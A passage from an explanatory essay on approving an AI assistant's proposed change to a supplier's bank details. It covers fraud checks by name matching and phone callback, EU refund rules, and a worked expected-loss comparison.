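A conventional prompt might read only "Update supplier record?" The fuller screen shows that the clerk asked for payments, that the assistant's change would redirect them, and that it affects more than one invoice. The assistant must not have permission to edit the phone number. If somebody changed that number last week, the manager should find out why before relying on it.

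The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that euro-area banks have had to offer a name check for euro transfers since October 2025. A mismatch is a good reason to stop, but a match doesn't rule out a thief with a similarly named account.

The company can't count on getting its money back, either. The EU's planned payment law includes a new right to a refund, but Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) describes it as a right for consumers deceived by someone impersonating their payment provider. A company deceived by someone impersonating its supplier would not qualify.

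Even from this screen, the manager can't tell whether to approve, because an honest email from Marlow Paper could produce the same screen. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a careful reader could find the right answer on the better screens, but here the manager has to ask Marlow Paper.

The manager should phone the number that was on file before the email arrived. Replying to the email, or calling a number given in it, may only reach the thief. Even an email from the supplier's real address isn't enough, because the thief may control the mailbox. The manager should ask the supplier to read out the new account number, since a busy person may agree to a number read to them without checking it.

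The software can make this phone call part of the approval by keeping the approve button inactive until the manager enters the name of the person who answered and the account number that person gave. It then compares that number with the one in the stored tool call. If they differ, the software blocks the change, even if the manager believes the request is genuine.

A call takes more effort than a click, but is worth it when the request is risky. Suppose, as before, that 1 in 20 emailed requests to change bank details is fraudulent, and that a wrong change loses $50,000. Accepting every request would lose an average of $2,500 per request. The phone call in the earlier example wrongly confirmed 5% of forged changes, which would reduce the average loss to $125. If the call costs $10 and 2% of genuine changes are wrongly refused, checking is better than refusing every change when a genuine change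 is worth more than about $145. It probably is, because without the change the company can no longer pay the supplier.

If nobody answers, the old account stays on file and the invoice remains unpaid. If Marlow Paper says it never sent the email, the manager refuses the change, blocks the thief's account number in every payment tool and tells the supplier that someone is using its name.
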